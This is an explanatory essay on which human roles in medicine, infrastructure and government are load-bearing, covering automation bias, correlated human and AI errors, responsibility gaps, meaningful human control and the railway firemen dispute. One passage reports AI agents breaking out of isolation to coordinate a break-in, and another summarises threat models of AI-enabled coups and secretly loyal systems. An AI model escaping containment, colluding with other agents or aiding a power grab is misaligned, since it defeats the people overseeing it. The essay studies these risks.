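# Load-bearing human roles: keeping human judgement and accountability in medicine, infrastructure and government

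## What is a load-bearing human role?

A load-bearing human role is a job, or part of a job, where removing the person makes the system worse at something it exists to do. Lift operators in tall buildings used to control the car's speed and direction by hand, stop it level with the floor and work the doors, as The Health Care Blog describes. Automation took over their job and lifts still carry people, so the role was not load-bearing. Grid controllers do have a load-bearing role. They keep an electricity network in balance, mostly by watching software do it, but if the software fails, a controller who knows the network can still run it by hand, telephoning power stations to raise or lower their output and sending crews to work the switches. Without controllers, the network might run just as well on most days, but nobody could restore it after the worst failures.

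Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found only one, lift operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. He counted jobs, so his figures cannot show whether anything else was lost with them (some buildings presumably lost someone who noticed who came in). The job also survived for decades after the arrival of the automatic lift, which Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950*, relaying an NPR report, dates to 1900. The article adds that Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable in one. The early machines may not have been full substitutes, since automatic doors came only in 1948. Even so, a job's long survival is poor evidence that it is load-bearing.

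### The building term

A load-bearing wall carries the weight of the floors and roof above it, while a partition only divides one room from another. The two can look alike under plaster, so anyone planning to knock a wall through has to find out which kind it is. Writers on management have borrowed the image loosely. In *Judgment Architecture*, for instance, Bockius advises companies to look for the load-bearing walls in a job before they renovate it with AI. The phrase has no settled technical definition, and related academic terms are not much better defined. Liu and Xu (2025) acknowledge in *Human-controllable AI* that "meaningful human control" still lacks a universally accepted definition, although diplomats and lawyers have argued over the term since the debates on autonomous weapons in 2013 and 2014.

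A human role can be defined as load-bearing if removing it would make the system worse at something it is meant to deliver, even after the people in charge have adjusted the rest of the system. The last condition makes this stricter than builders' usage, since they call a wall load-bearing even if a steel beam could replace it. Here, a role does not count if a second sensor or a redesigned form could do the job as well as the person did.

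Whether a role is load-bearing also depends on what the system is "meant to deliver". A parole board should predict correctly who will reoffend and give the prisoner a hearing he can recognise as fair. A board member who adds nothing to the predictions may still be needed for that kind of hearing. If removing a role would leave all the results unchanged or better, the role is make-work, however hard its holder works. Finding that out takes trials, simulations or good records.

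People who argue about such roles often confuse whether the system needs the function with whether the function needs a human. On Bessen's account, boarding-house keepers dwindled because demand for boarding houses fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. In both cases, the function itself went away. With lift operators, the function remains, since something still has to stop the lift level with the floor, but it doesn't have to be a person. People defending human roles very often show that the function is necessary and only assume that it needs a human. For example, "Somebody has to check the dose" establishes that the dose needs checking, but not that a person has to check it.

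Most jobs also combine several functions, and some can be load-bearing while others are not. Bessen stresses that automating a task is different from automating an occupation. Cash machines took over much of the work of handling notes, yet the number of US bank tellers grew afterwards, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. His data end well before today's AI systems, and he allowed that future systems might take over whole jobs, but the distinction still holds. A role can be load-bearing for one hour a week and make-work for the rest, which is roughly what one would expect when an employer keeps someone for emergencies.

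### What a role may carry

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law-review article, argues that policymakers who require a human in an automated process rarely say what that person is there to do. It lists nine possible purposes, including both "admirable and distasteful" ones. The serious purposes fall into four loads when grouped by what would be missing without the person, and the rule of law adds a fifth.

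People usually think of a load-bearing human role as one that catches errors. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse claimants of fraud and begin seizing their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues cite an error rate of 93 per cent for those accusations, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much the reviewers helped, and 44 per cent is still a high error rate.

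Weighing values is a different kind of work, because there may be no error to catch. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses one. A doctor can correct the estimate, but someone must still decide how much extra danger to accept for the sake of a belief, and more data on bleeding will not answer that. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a similar argument from economists that when predictions become easy to get, knowing what to want and what would count as success becomes more valuable in some tasks and less valuable in others.

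Someone may also have to answer for the outcome. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that with a human in the loop, the public can trust that someone will bear the consequences of a mistake, and that person has a reason to avoid making one. This incentive works only if the person can act on it. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may fairly take responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Someone who lacks these merely takes the blame when things go wrong.

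The grid controller restores service when automation fails. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from the research laboratory of the bank Santander, gives the general reason for keeping a person in this role. AI systems tend to fail together when conditions are new, ambiguous or hostile, whereas people do not usually fail at the same moment and from the same cause. The paper bases this argument on other people's research and reports no new measurements. The argument assumes that the person has kept up the skill and knows what state the system is in when it hands over control.

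Engineers pay the least attention to the last load, checking those in power. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that under the rule of law, anyone who dispenses justice must also be liable to judgement under the same laws. The reviewer finds it unsurprising that some of the strongest interest in automatic verdicts comes from authoritarian legal systems. Relying on people also checks power more crudely, because a government that needs thousands of officials to carry out an order has to reckon with some of them refusing, leaking it or just being slow. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar idea, friction roles, in which humans are included to slow a process down.

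Two of the nine purposes that Crootof and colleagues list carry none of these loads. A "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about automation, and they suspect that many humans in the loop today are stand-ins. A "warm body" is there to keep the job. Protecting people's work is a respectable aim, but it should be justified as a benefit to workers. Crootof and colleagues note that saving doctors' jobs may not help patients if the doctors who stay injure more of them.

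### Where the person stands

What a person can be responsible for depends a good deal on their position in relation to the machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of checking an emergency department head scan for bleeding inside the skull to map who does what in four such positions.

The radiologist may decide with machine advice. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and she reads the scan, considers the history and makes the diagnosis. In a less direct role, she approves each output. The software writes the report, but nothing reaches the emergency team until she signs it. Less directly still, she may monitor and intervene. The software alerts the team itself, while she watches the list and can cancel an alert or add a patient it missed. In the least direct role, she doesn't review individual scans.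 She and a clinical safety officer set rules in advance, such as the probability at which the software may raise an alarm and the kinds of patient it must leave to a doctor, and they audit the results every month for falling accuracy. The audit can protect future patients, but it comes too late for a patient whose bleed the software missed the day before.

One way to tell the positions apart is to ask what happens if the radiologist falls asleep. If she decides or must approve, no report goes out, but if she only monitors, the alerts go out without her. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) builds its scheme on this difference. It defines a human as "in the loop" when the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and "on the loop" when the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux argue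 that these roles differ in kind, whereas an older and influential scale of automation puts "acts if the human approves" and "acts unless the human vetoes in time" on neighbouring steps, as though one were only slightly more automatic than the other.

Deciding and approving are both gates, but they are different jobs. *Metis AI* (2026) distinguishes a human who performs the task with a machine's support from one who reviews what the machine has done, and treats review as a poor substitute wherever the task involves relationships, norms and answering to others. Baum and Laux offer a useful test, which is whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the machine. A radiologist who reads the scan before turning on the machine's highlighting clearly could. If she looks first at the highlighted area, it is harder to tell, and she is less useful as an independent check.

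*LERA* (2026) argues that human judgement governs a system only if it comes before the action and the system cannot bypass it. Baum and Laux reply, in effect, that a person whose approval is required but who approves everything oversees nothing, and that a trained monitor with real power to intervene may protect people better. Their case is stronger, because a compulsory approval step ensures that somebody presses the button but not that they have checked what they are approving. *LERA* is still right that even a diligent monitor cannot prevent harm if the veto comes after it.

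Where a human should sit in a decision depends on more than the size of the danger. Liu and Xu would let AI act alone on routine, low-risk work, require supervision for moderate risks and leave the final decision on high-risk matters to humans. That is a sensible default, but Baum and Laux point to emergency braking in a self-driving car, where the stakes are very high and the event is over before a human could react, so a person can only set the limits beforehand.

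### Terms for how judgement works and fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A radiologist who sees what looks like a bleed, reads the software's estimate of "probability 2 per cent" and does not flag the scan is probably showing automation bias. Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's outputs without examining them. A reviewer with ten minutes to clear forty reports will do this even without any bias.

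Discretion is the authority to choose between lawful outcomes based on the circumstances of a case. US federal judges can sentence below the sentencing guidelines, which are now only advisory, while a clerk who must apply a fixed formula has no discretion. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and legal liability is one form of it.

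Human review, in which a person examines a machine's output before it takes effect, is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result. This standard is hard to meet. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people largely cannot do what such policies ask of them.

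### What machines can do in late 2026

For a long time, people could defend almost any human role by pointing out that machines could not do the work well enough. As of October 2026, the strongest AI systems match or beat trained people at many analysis, programming and prediction tasks, and can complete long assignments with little supervision. They also fail at some things that people find easy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a jagged frontier that machines cross quickly in some places and slowly in others.

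Some writers still hold that part of human judgement will always be beyond machines. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that people can understand and respond to situations in ways that nobody can write down as rules. That may be true of some judgements, but it is a forecast when used to justify keeping a particular role, and forecasts in this field have been wrong in both directions. Bessen recalls that researchers in 2013 classed 37 occupations as fully automatable with the technology of the day, but none had been fully automated three years later.

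Rodríguez Arias and colleagues handle the problem by scheduling a review of such reasons. Their protocol scores the loss of resilience from automating a role between 0 and 1, and keeps the human if the score is 0.70 or above. It lowers the projected score by 0.02 a year, on the assumption that AI grows more reliable. If a role stays human today on that ground alone, and its projected score falls below 0.70 within five years, it is reviewed at that point. The laboratory chose these numbers itself and they shouldn't be relied on, but scheduling a review is good practice for any role kept human because of the mistakes machines make. It is much less useful for a role whose holder has to answer for the outcome, because even a program that never misread a scan couldn't be held to account by losing a licence.

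## Why keep a person where a machine may do better?

Suppose software reads head scans more accurately than a radiologist. She may still catch some of its mistakes, but philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers give reasons for keeping people that would hold even if she caught none. They argue that someone has to be responsible for harm, that only a fellow citizen may pass certain judgements, that people must control the systems they build, and that rulers behave better when they need other people's cooperation. These arguments support quite different roles, and some don't support having a radiologist read scans.

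### People and machines make different mistakes

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues want people kept in some roles because machines tend to fail together. Their argument depends on how errors overlap:

1. A second check protects only against errors that the checker does not share.
2. Machines share more of their errors with one another than with people.
3. So a person can add protection that another machine would not.

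A machine and a second reader might each get 100 of every 1,000 scans wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 10 scans. If the second reader is a copy of the machine, both will be wrong on the same 100, and the second check will catch none of those errors. Between these extremes, the share of scans that both get wrong is p² + φp(1 − p), where p is the error rate and φ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

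*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured such correlations on 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a model is lying or a plan is unsafe. Panels of three crowdworkers answered them, as did two language models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between the two models. The middle rows of this table apply those figures to the scans.

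| Second reader | Correlation of errors | Scans both get wrong, per 1,000 | Machine's 100 errors that the second reader gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with unrelated errors | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Person | 0.41 | 47 | 53 |
| Different model | 0.60 | 64 | 36 |
| Copy of the same model | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The table is only an illustration, since Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models did badly at, and the people and models each got more than a third of the questions wrong. Its figures also depend on the person being as accurate as the machine, which is in doubt. If she gets 300 scans in 1,000 wrong and the correlation stays at 0.41, both are wrong on about 86, so she is right on 14 of the machine's 100 errors. With these correlations, the different model becomes the better checker once her error rate passes about 17 per cent. The argument therefore weakens as machines become more accurate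 than people, even if people still make different mistakes.

There is good evidence that machines share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, versus 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

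Polling many models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. Separate AI agents can also fail together by communicating. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which OpenAI meant to isolate about 1,200 agents. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

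How much people's errors differ from machines' seems to depend on the task. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two specially trained models and a panel of 48 experts judged 89 management pitches. The models and the panel were both wrong on 20, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were unrelated. Forecasting looks less promising, because *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and models tended to err in the same direction, and that rewording the models' instructions was unlikely to change this reliably.

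Even when people and models make different errors, somebody has to work out which to believe. In the study by Shi and colleagues, always choosing correctly between the human and machine answers would have raised accuracy from 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone to 78 per cent. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human or machine answers. Even with the best selection rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the model beat crowdworkers by about 19 points. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and combining their answers added 0.4 points.

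Defenders of the second check can reply that crowdworkers are not radiologists, and that a hospital can send every disagreement to a third reader instead of choosing an answer by comparing how confident the first two were. A third reader costs money but makes use of the disagreement. The reply is strongest if the radiologist reads the scan before she sees the software's answer, since people in both studies rarely corrected the model once they had seen its suggestions. It also leaves open whether a very different kind of machine could provide the same independence.

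### Somebody has to be responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm and nobody had enough control to answer for it.

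A missed meeting is something society can put down to bad luck, and Matthias points out that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Killing is different. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs:

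1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, as a rule, nobody can justly answer for the people it kills.
2. When a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers and commander do not control the choice, and nobody can punish the machine.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the second premise by considering each candidate for blame in turn. Programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and blaming them for what it later learns would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. A commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but these weapons, unlike shells, pick their own targets. He thinks the machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy or remorse. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature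 enough to take the blame themselves.

Neither philosopher concludes that a human should approve every strike or every diagnosis. Matthias considers software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He dismisses a human checker as a trivial solution, because if every machine had an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. That argument doesn't hold for a hospital that has both and wants the expert for the difficult cases. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to force the human out of the decision. A pilot who fires because software has labelled an aircraft hostile already depends on a decision that he didn't make.

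The usual objection is that companies can answer for a machine's failures instead. A manufacturer can explain what happened, compensate the victims and withdraw the product, even if none of its employees could have foreseen the failure. Törnberg wants identifiable people or organisations that run AI agents to be accountable for them, backed by records of what the agents did. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for military robots' actions in advance, which they call a "blank check".

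Sparrow thinks it unjust to punish an officer for something he could not control. An officer who has volunteered has less to complain of, but it is still strange to punish him as if he had made the choice. By Sparrow's standard, nobody can punish a company either, because companies cannot suffer any more than robots can. Yet courts fine companies, and few people think the fines meaningless. His standard seems right for guilt but too demanding for the rest of accountability. Liability rules can make a company pay and explain, but relatives who want someone to be guilty of a death may get nothing from that.

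So the responsibility argument supports naming people or organisations with real authority over whether and how to use a system, and sometimes supports not using the system. It is a much weaker reason to have someone approve each output.

### Judgement by someone who could be judged

Two American law professors, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, accept that appeals to machine error will wear thin as the technology improves. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) therefore offers an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy:

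1. In a democracy, those who pass judgement on others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A machine cannot stand trial.
3. So a machine should not replace a judge or juror, however accurate it is.

They develop the idea through the criminal jury. A juror who decides whether a stranger's fear was reasonable knows that another jury could one day decide the same question about her. On this view, the legal system will not be ready for machine jurors until machines can also be defendants.

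One objection is that the roles often could not realistically be reversed. A judge with a secure salary will probably never face eviction, and one who is a citizen cannot be deported. The best answer is that the judge need only be subject to the same law, however unlikely a reversal is. This answer works for criminal trials, since a judge who commits fraud can go to prison for it. It does little for immigration cases, where the judge applies a law that could never apply to him.

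In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes a more general case against such a right. He considers the main grounds for it, including accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to third parties, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He would rather give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Calibration normally means that predicted risks match what happens. For example, about 20 per cent of the people given a 20 per cent risk of missing their court date do miss it. Huq also wants the right to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

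Huq's case is strong against a right that covers every official decision. Someone waiting for a tax refund probably wants it to be correct and quick, and gains little from knowing that the official who calculated it also pays tax. But better calibration doesn't answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who are concerned with how citizens stand towards one another when one punishes another. They give no way to decide how much extra error that concern justifies. If human juries wrongly convicted ten more people in every thousand than a machine would, those ten could reasonably ask why they should go to prison for the sake of democratic equality. Some people would still keep the jury, but fewer would if it wrongly convicted a hundred more in every thousand.

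### Control without approving every decision

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires its outcomes to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Liu and Xu explain that the conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

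The resulting argument can be put this way:

1. People can fairly answer for what a system does only if they have meaningful control over it.
2. They have such control only if the system meets the tracking and tracing conditions.
3. So nobody should use a system that fails either condition, whether or not a person approves its outputs.

Meeting these conditions has little to do with approving outputs, as the scan software shows. Suppose the hospital is especially worried about patients on blood thinners, for whom a small bleed is more dangerous, but the software ignores medication. The software then fails the tracking condition, even if a radiologist clicks "approve". If the developers never tested it on children and nobody responsible for it knows this, it fails the tracing condition too. A safety officer who knows this and bars the software from reading children's scans can help to meet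 both conditions without looking at a scan.

Liu and Xu report that the United States has objected to meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous, and that international humanitarian law has not adopted it. It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track. A hospital manager may want short queues while a patient wants the software to miss nothing, and the two conditions don't determine whose reasons take priority. The main reply, which Liu and Xu also describe, is to turn the conditions into tasks, responsibilities and required skills for particular people over the whole life of a system. This works better for tracing than for tracking, because a job description can specify who must understand the software but can't resolve a conflict over its purpose.

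*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To have it, people must be able to revise their goals, detect problems, intervene effectively, and keep the parts of the system working towards the same ends. The paper adds that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A radiologist who stops reading every scan may still control whether her department finds bleeds in time, if its audits would reveal a problem and she could switch the software off. If the audits are too weak to reveal a problem, she has lost control at both levels and may not notice.

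### Rulers who need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is about how people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Its main argument can be put like this:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and consent.
2. AI could increasingly supply the work and make the consent less necessary.
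3. So people could gradually lose their power to make these institutions serve them.

As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want because of their own incentives, without anyone intending it. A company automates to keep up with its rivals, and a government that draws most of its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from a general strike.

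Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI systems could do much of the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse a would-be dictator's orders. Davidson and colleagues worry in particular about systems built to be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to a faction, and about a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

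Both arguments assume that officials sometimes refuse, but many officials in history have obeyed. The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men. In July 1942 the battalion was ordered to murder the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward at first, and others found ways to stop once the shooting had begun. Most of the men took part, although they could have refused without serious punishment. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day and tens of thousands by the end of 1943.

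When Wolfgang Kapp and his allies seized Berlin in March 1920, many senior civil servants refused his orders, the central bank refused to release money to him and the unions called a general strike. He gave up within days. The officials had a lawful government to stay loyal to and could see that many others were refusing. The policemen at Józefów, by contrast, faced an order from their own government, and any man who refused had to step out in front of his comrades.

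The record of obedience also leaves out the orders that leaders never gave because they expected trouble. Nobody can count those orders, so the cases historians can study probably make the need for human cooperation look like a weaker check than it is. Even people who obey can become witnesses. Browning could reconstruct the massacre largely because West German prosecutors questioned more than 200 of the battalion's men in the 1960s. Software might leave better records, or none, depending on who controls the logs.

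Rulers' need for people's cooperation seems to be an unreliable check on them, but one still worth having, especially against an open break with the law. Other checks could take its place. Davidson and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and letting independent auditors look for hidden loyalties in them. Such a system might refuse more consistently than police officers do, but whoever gained the power to retrain it could remove the refusal from every copy at once.

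Giving people unnecessary jobs would not restore the influence they lost. If an institution can do without its workers, they gain no leverage by threatening to strike, however many of them it employs. An official whose signature the law requires still has some power after a machine has taken over the rest of the job, but only while those in charge respect the law. The argument is mainly about what happens when they stop respecting it.

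### Where a person must decide each case

Only the legitimacy argument clearly requires a person to decide each case, and it covers a narrow range of decisions, mainly criminal convictions and punishments. Better machines don't directly weaken this argument, but as they improve, keeping the jury means giving up more accuracy.

Under the argument from political dependence, people are needed wherever the state uses force, in large enough numbers that their refusal would stop an operation. They do not have to examine each case in detail. A police force could let software plan patrols and still rely on human officers to make arrests. Having one official review each welfare claim, by contrast, would do little to prevent a coup.

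The argument that people and machines make different mistakes supports having a person read scans a second time where measurements show that the errors caught are worth the cost. That may mean every scan, a sample of them or only the doubtful ones. If a differently built machine did the checking better than a person, the argument would favour the machine.

Responsibility and control require human authority over the system as a whole. Törnberg would have people decide its purposes and acceptable risks, and let AI agents work within those limits without a person intervening in every decision. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, argues that a human in the loop is not enough, and that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does when they design it, use it and review it afterwards. Longo also warns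 that unless an organisation assigns these responsibilities explicitly, the blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine. In the hospital, that would probably be the radiologist who signs the reports, even if other people chose the software and decided how many scans she had to approve in an hour.

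## How can a needed role be told from make-work?

On a steam locomotive, the engineer drove and the fireman kept the furnace burning. Diesel locomotives have no furnace, and when American railways began running them in the early 1930s they put one man in the cab. *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* recounts that in 1935 the firemen's union threatened to strike against the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad and won the addition of a fireman to help the engineer. A national agreement extended the arrangement in 1937. The firemen stayed even after diesels came to haul over 97 per cent of freight, a figure Kemp gives in *Railroad Work Rules and New Technology*.

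The country took decades to decide whether this was make-work, though it looks like a plain case. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), one of several panels that presidents appointed to look into the dispute, called it the most studied labour issue in America.

### Useful work in an unnecessary job

In 1959 the railways launched a publicity campaign against "featherbedding", the practice of making employers pay for more labour than they need. They claimed it cost them $500 million a year. The unions answered that a fireman on a diesel watched the left-hand side of the track, passed signals to the engineer, made repairs while the train was moving and could take over if the engineer collapsed.

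The railways and the unions disagreed about less than they claimed. Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963) pointed out that the railways accepted that most of the firemen's work on freight trains was necessary. They argued only that other crew members could do it alongside their own work. The unions hinted that some firemen on daylight runs in the yards were unnecessary.

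In 1962, after more than a year of study, a presidential commission recommended phasing out more than 40,000 firemen on freight and yard engines but keeping them on fast passenger trains, as Time's *Railroads* reported. Passenger trains had only two men in the cab, so nobody else was there to keep a lookout. The D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R* (1969) records the further condition that no yard engine should run without a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver lets go.

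The unions rejected the report, and in 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration, which Time described as the first it had imposed in peacetime. The arbitrators ruled that 90 per cent of the firemen's jobs should go, as The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported, and let the union choose which tenth of the crews would keep one. But their first finding, which the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted, was that nothing in the record supported the charge that firemen were "paid to do nothing". The firemen did useful work, but the railways could do without the job because a brakeman usually rode in the same cab. Seeing that someone is busy is therefore a poor way to tell whether their role is load-bearing.

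### What happened after the firemen left

Over the next few years the railways cut about 18,000 firemen's jobs, and accidents rose between 1964 and 1966. The unions blamed the cuts. A federal district court said that accidents had been rising before the award too, and that any link to crew size was speculation. On appeal in 1968, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the evidence inconclusive and left the decision to legislatures, so Arkansas could keep requiring a crew of six, including a fireman, on most long freight trains.

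The union tried again in 1970 with econometric charts and doctors' testimony about the stress on engineers working without a fireman. Emergency Board No. 177 noted that every neutral member of the earlier boards had found firemen unnecessary on freight and yard diesels except in rare conditions, and it saw nothing in the new evidence to overturn that finding. Between 1966 and 1974, deaths among railway employees stayed level per hour worked, while injuries rose slightly.

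The cuts are therefore unlikely to have caused a large rise in deaths, but a small rise could easily go unnoticed in those numbers. Trains were also getting longer and faster, and more cars were using the level crossings. Comparing crews that kept a fireman with crews that lost one would not have settled the question either, because the union was supposed to keep firemen on the crews where safety or workload was most concerning. It would have been better to compare states that protected firemen's jobs by law with states that did not. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co* (1966) cites a railway spokesman's estimate that laws in 13 states protected about a quarter of freight and yard firemen's jobs. If accidents had risen by 10 per cent in those states and by 15 per cent elsewhere, the difference would have been some evidence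 that firemen prevented accidents, provided traffic had changed in similar ways.

The savings are easier to see, though the railways probably overstated them. They estimated savings of over $1 billion in six years, and said that restoring 18,000 firemen would cost $233 million a year, or about $13,000 each. In the Arkansas case they counted the wages of the men they wanted to remove but left out extra pay for engineers working alone, overtime and the cost of slower running. Someone who thinks a role is make-work should at least subtract the cost of doing without it from the wages saved.

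Canada reached much the same outcome sooner. After two strikes and a Royal Commission, its union accepted that diesel locomotives did not need firemen. In the United States, the debate has since shifted to whether a freight train needs a second crew member at all.

### Paying for work nobody wants

Federal law bans featherbedding only narrowly. Section 8(b)(6) of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 forbids unions to make an employer pay for work that nobody does or is going to do. The Supreme Court considered two practices under this section in 1953. In one case, newspapers often received advertisements as ready-made moulds, but union printers set the same advertisements in type again, corrected the proofs and melted the type down. In the other, a union demanded that a theatre in Akron, Ohio, hire a local orchestra it did not want whenever a travelling band came to play. The Court found neither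 practice unlawful, because the printers did set the type and the musicians did offer to play.

The printers' work was almost pure make-work, and it was legal. Senator Robert Taft, one of the Act's sponsors, had doubted that a court could decide how many workers a job needs, and the firemen's case makes that doubt hard to dismiss. A role can therefore survive every legal challenge without anyone having shown that it does any good.

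New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own cars since 1949. Its legislature justified the ban mainly by fire risk, arguing that trained attendants would make sure drivers turned off their engines and put out their cigarettes. It also cited the difficulty of self-service for older and disabled drivers. Drivers in nearly every other state pump their own petrol and fires at the pump are rare, which is unusually good evidence against the fire argument. Oregon, the last other state with a general ban, lifted it in 2023. Helping disabled drivers is a better reason, but it justifies having an attendant available on request, not banning self-service for everyone else.

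The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts, has been more candid. It has raised security concerns, but it says openly that it wants to keep its members' jobs. The union struck for three days in October 2024, largely over pay and automation. The contract that followed, which runs until September 2030, bars fully automated equipment and allows semi-automated cranes only on agreed terms. Press reports said those terms included hiring more dockworkers.

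The dockworkers' union on the Pacific coast made a different bargain in 1960. It let employers mechanise, and in return they paid $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Both agreements shared the gains from machines with workers, but the Pacific one did not require employers to staff cranes with workers who were not needed.

### Asking the people who do the work

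The anthropologist David Graeber based his theory in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) on the assumption that workers know whether their own jobs matter. He defined a bullshit job as paid work so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify it, although they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. He relied on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world.

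Two of Graeber's types are relevant to human review. "Box tickers" let an organisation claim to be doing something that it is not. "Duct tapers" fix problems that should not exist, like a clerk who retypes figures from one computer system into another because nobody has connected the two. Everything would stop today without the clerk, but his role does not meet the definition of load-bearing, because connecting the systems would do the job as well.

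Magdalena Soffia, Alex Wood and Brendan Burchell tested Graeber's theory of bullshit jobs in *Alienation Is Not "Bullshit"*, using large surveys of working conditions in Europe. In 2015 only 4.8 per cent of workers said they rarely or never felt that their work was useful, and the share had fallen since 2005. Refuse collectors and cleaners, whom Graeber considered essential, were more likely to feel that their work was useless than the clerical workers whose jobs he suspected of being so. The sociologists found that this feeling was associated with bad management and a lack of respect, and thought Marx's idea of alienation explained it better than Graeber's theory did.

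Part of the gap between 37 and 4.8 per cent surely comes from the wording. Someone who sells garden furniture may think the work is useful without thinking it contributes to the world. Simon Walo's *"Bullshit" After All?* (2023) found that 19 per cent of American workers rarely or never felt their work was useful or good for society. The share was higher in finance and sales, even after allowing for working conditions. Graeber may have been partly right about which jobs people find pointless while greatly overstating how many there are.

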